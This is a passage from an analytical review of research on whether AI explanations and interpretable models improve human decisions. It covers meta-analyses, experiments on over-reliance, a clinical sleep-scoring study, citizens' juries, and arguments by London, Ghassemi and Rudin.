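Even this estimate may be too high. Haag graded each study's risk of bias, checking for problems such as an unclear method of assigning people to groups or leaving more than a tenth of participants out of the analysis. The added effect of explanations was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The benefit of having help at all, by contrast, was larger in the low-risk studies (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37).

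The type of explanation made no clear difference either. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe how a case would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Haag left out studies in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, so the results don't show whether explanations help people learn over time.

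In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone (g = −0.23). Combining the two brought gains when people were better than the AI, but losses when the AI was better, as one would expect if people reject some good advice and can't reliably spot bad advice. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a successor in which AI agents find new experiments and extract the results, gives a g of −0.35. The intervals overlap (−0.39 to −0.07 and −0.52 to −0.18), so the two estimates are not good evidence that combinations have become worse.

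These results are compatible with Haag's, because a person with advice can do better than a person without it and still do worse than the model alone.

### A visible model whose mistakes were harder to catch

Most of this evidence concerns black boxes with an explanation added afterwards, as Haag notes of the pooled studies. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested models that people could read. In this well-known series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The researchers varied the number of features and whether participants could see how the model worked or only its predictions. The models were functionally identical, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from what they saw on the screen.

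People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output. Molnar's textbook informally defines interpretability in similar terms, so by that standard the small visible model was more interpretable. But people did not follow it more closely when doing so would have helped them. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes when they could see how it worked. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

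This counts against the idea that being able to read a model makes users good at finding its faults, though some people may still find faults that way. The participants looked at one case at a time and had no special reason to study the model as a whole, whereas the doctors who worried about the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data were reviewing a rule before anyone used it.

### Professionals who liked the explanations

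Many experiments use members of the public, who may care less about the result than professionals do. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) worked with eight professionals who score sleep recordings. They marked arousals, or brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings from a clinic. A neural network suggested where arousals began. In some sessions the scorers saw its suggestions from the start, and in others they scored the recording first and then used the suggestions to check their work.

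The version that Kraft and colleagues call a "white box" used the same network as the version without explanations. It also let the scorers see the network's confidence over time, the threshold at which it reported an arousal, and feature attributions for the signals behind each suggestion.

The scorers preferred the explanations. On a scale of 1 to 10, they rated their trust in the network at 8.8 with explanations and 7.3 without, and their confidence in their own unaided scoring at 8.4. Seven of the eight would use the system as it was or with small changes.

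The effect on the scorers' work is harder to judge. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of marked arousals that were real with the share of real arousals that were marked. A perfect score is 1. The ratio is the scorers' F1 divided by the network's.

| How scorers used the network | Scorers' F1 | Network's F1 | Ratio | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To check their work, no explanations | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 38 min |
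| To check their work, explanations | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 66 min |
| From the start, no explanations | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 18 min |
| From the start, explanations | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 36 min |

Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance by about 30% when scorers used the network as a check. This figure compares the ratio of the scorers' F1 to the network's, which was 0.90 with explanations and 0.69 without. But each condition used a different patient's recording, and the network did worse on the one with explanations. The scorers' own F1 rose by only about 13%, from 0.52 to 0.59, and the rest of the improvement comes from dividing by the network's lower score. Even the 13% could reflect an easier recording, since all eight scorers worked on the same recording within each condition. When they used the network from the start, their F1 was slightly lower with explanations.

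The explanations also roughly doubled scoring time, partly because people had instructions to engage with them. One scorer wrote that the work went much faster with explanations. That was true in the session where this scorer saw suggestions from the start, but checking finished work took the scorer about twice as long with explanations as without.

Whether the network helped the scorers depended on which labels they were judged by. The network was trained on labels from the clinic's routine work. Judged by the clinic's labels, the scorers averaged 0.42 alone and 0.56 after checking their work against the network, which scored 0.70. All eight scorers improved but remained below the network, as in the pooled studies. But when Kraft and colleagues judged them by a consensus of the scorers and the clinic's labels, they averaged 0.57 both with and without the network, which scored 0.51. The network's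 suggestions had moved the scorers towards the clinic's labelling habits, and they missed fewer arousals but marked more that were not in the consensus.

A person's trust in a model may reveal little about the quality of their decisions, and uncritical reliance can look like good judgement when the model's advice is good. One scorer believed that the network had marked 95% of arousals correctly, and had the lowest F1 of all the scorers when measured against the consensus. This scorer's false alarms rose from 156 to 236 after they checked against the network. In another session, the same person looked only at the places the network had flagged, accepted nearly all of them, and finished in five minutes. Their arousal count was still the most accurate in that condition by the clinic's labels, because the network did well on that recording.

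The explanations gave scorers a possible reason to doubt the network. Professional guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain waves, but a chart of the most important signals ranked breathing movements and pulse highest. Scorers noticed that the network used different data from what they usually look at, and one suggested giving brain waves more weight. They still rated the explanations 8.5 out of 10 for plausibility. The chart itself may be unreliable, because the attribution method compared the signals with random noise, which Kraft and colleagues say can distort some channels.

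### Explanations as a reason to defer

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied how an explanation might encourage people to follow bad advice. In an online experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from a random forest. The forest was normally right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that only half of its advice was correct. About half the participants also saw SHAP values for each prediction.

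When the advice was no better than a coin toss, following it left people with about 0.4 fewer correct answers each. On average, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times in 12, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the model was, and how responsible it was for the outcome. Those who found it more transparent also tended to rate it as more competent and more responsible, and both ratings were associated with more harmful switches. The researchers estimated this indirect effect of perceived transparency at 0.43. The direct effect was −0.26, meaning fewer harmful switches, perhaps because some people used what they understood to resist bad advice. The total effect was 0.17, so people who found the model more transparent made somewhat more harmful switches overall. Matschak and colleagues conclude that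 explanations can reduce over-reliance and increase it at the same time.

This account is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The researchers randomized who saw an explanation, not who found the model transparent. People who readily follow advice may simply rate the system highly on everything. Seeing an explanation correlated at 0.105 with harmful switches and 0.039 with helpful ones. With 200 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant, so explanations had no clear effect on either kind of switch.

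The same problem affects research on trust. In this experiment, trust had a correlation of 0.77 with perceived transparency but only 0.10 with seeing an explanation. Studies that measure both transparency and trust by questionnaire can therefore greatly overstate how much transparency increases trust. If some of the 90 studies that Atf and Lewis pooled did this, even the weak correlation they found may exaggerate the effect of adding an explanation.

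### When people can look at the evidence

An explanation describes how a model reached its answer, but a person may learn more from facts that bear on whether the answer is right. Warren and colleagues tested this with 208 people, who each saw eight factual claims with a language model's verdict of true or false. Half of the verdicts were wrong. People either accepted each verdict or said the claim needed more research. They could open two documents on which the model had based its verdict.

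One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's level of certainty, and the third saw only the verdict and the certainty.

| Explanation | Accepted correct verdicts | Accepted wrong verdicts | Opened all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

All three groups accepted correct verdicts more often than wrong ones, by similar margins of 37 to 39 percentage points. The small differences in acceptance between groups were not statistically significant, and the explanations did not change reported trust. But people with an explanation were much less likely to open all the documents. They seem to have used it partly as a summary, which would save time but be risky if the explanation was inaccurate.

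People said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the documents is why the explanations did not increase over-reliance, unlike in some earlier work. This is reasonable, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show what people would have done without them.

The results on trust are unclear. Across all participants, trust had a correlation of 0.425 with accepting verdicts, but the paper also reports a negative correlation within each of the three groups. The groups barely differed in average trust or acceptance, so these results cannot both be right, and one probably has the wrong sign.

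### Explanations that depend on trust

An explanation that increases reliance could help someone who trusts a model too little and harm someone who trusts it too much. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried matching the explanation to the participant's trust. When trust fell below 5 out of 10, the assistant gave reasons for its answer. When trust rose above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. They tested this on the doctors' task and on school science questions answered by members of the public.

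When trust was low, supporting reasons reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10% to 19%. When trust was high, opposing reasons reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Showing the same kind of explanation for every case worked less well. Doctors who always saw supporting reasons made worse decisions overall than those who never saw any.

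These benefits are larger than the pooled studies would suggest, but they did not come from transparency. The researchers generated the assistant's answers at random, setting how often they would be right, and GPT-4o wrote reasons to fit each answer. Those reasons served as arguments for and against an answer. They could not show how the assistant had reached it, because the assistant had not reasoned at all. An explanation can therefore improve decisions even when it does not reflect how the model giving the advice works.

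Some of the benefit may also have come from slowing people down, because participants had to wait 15 seconds after seeing supporting reasons before they could answer. In a separate test on science questions, a 10-second pause with no explanation reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A 10-second message saying that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low.

Using this method requires knowing how much a person trusts the model at each moment. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people after every case, which would be tiresome in a clinic. They also tried to infer trust from people's behaviour, but their estimates were not accurate enough.

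### What people say they want

People may want explanations even if explanations do little to improve their decisions. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 non-experts. People valued interpretability in many applications, and thought it more important when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they put accuracy first.

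After longer discussion, people's preferences varied more by setting. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors voted on three AI systems with different combinations of accuracy and explainability, in two healthcare settings and two others. In healthcare, they favoured accuracy because the decisions would affect patients and society and because accuracy could make services more efficient. In the other settings, they valued explainability as much as accuracy or more, partly because people who know why a decision went against them can learn from it and improve their chances next time.

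The juries had only 36 members, so they are a poor guide to how many people hold each view, but the jurors' reasons are more informative. A patient mostly wants the right diagnosis, while a rejected job applicant might also want to know what to change, which accuracy alone cannot provide.

Both projects asked people to choose between accuracy and interpretability, and Rudin would object that on many problems they don't have to.

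### What should earn trust?

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors have long accepted treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium works. Theories about why a treatment should work have often turned out to be wrong. London concluded that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, carefully testing whether something works can matter more than explaining how it works.

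This explains why it can be reasonable to use a black box, and it fits what the jurors wanted in healthcare. But it doesn't settle which test is good enough. The only test that would have revealed the pneumonia network's danger to people with asthma was a trial in which doctors acted on its predictions, which would have put patients at risk. Unlike a pill, which has the same contents in every hospital, a model can also become less accurate when the patients or the way staff keep records change, so one good trial is not enough.

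Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a similar argument in 2021, but about explanations. They called current explanation methods "a false hope" for decisions about individual patients, as quoted by Atf and Lewis. A heatmap on an X-ray, for example, shows which region influenced a network's output but not which features of that region mattered, so the doctor has to guess whether those features were a good basis for the output. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended thorough testing, including at hospitals that did not supply the training data, and warned against requiring explanations.

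Haag's results support their doubts, since explanations added little to the advice, and least in the most careful studies. But their criticism is about explanations of black boxes, and it does not apply in the same way to a short rule list or a GAM, because people read the model itself. Rudin agrees with them that explanations of black boxes are a poor basis for serious decisions, but disagrees about what to do instead.

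Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should have a model whose reasoning they can check. Rudin and colleagues write that interpretable models can create distrust as well as trust, and that they "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them" (quoted in Atf and Lewis). By this standard, a higher trust rating is an improvement only if the model deserves that trust.

Checking can also catch errors that testing cannot. If a clerk has typed the wrong number of past arrests into a defendant's record, a model's high average accuracy doesn't help that defendant. With Rudin's three-rule list, the defendant's lawyer could see which entry led to the prediction and dispute it, but with a secret model such as COMPAS, the lawyer might never find the mistake.

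This argument's weak point is its assumption that people who can check a model will do so, and do it well. In the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing the model made people worse at catching large errors. A defendant's lawyer has a much stronger motive to look for a mistake than someone estimating apartment prices online, and a team that reviews a whole model before its release has more time than a doctor with a full waiting room. These experiments did not test whether such people find more faults in readable models than in explained black boxes. Haag recommends comparing decisions made with the two kinds of model, now that more user studies are beginning to include interpretable ones.
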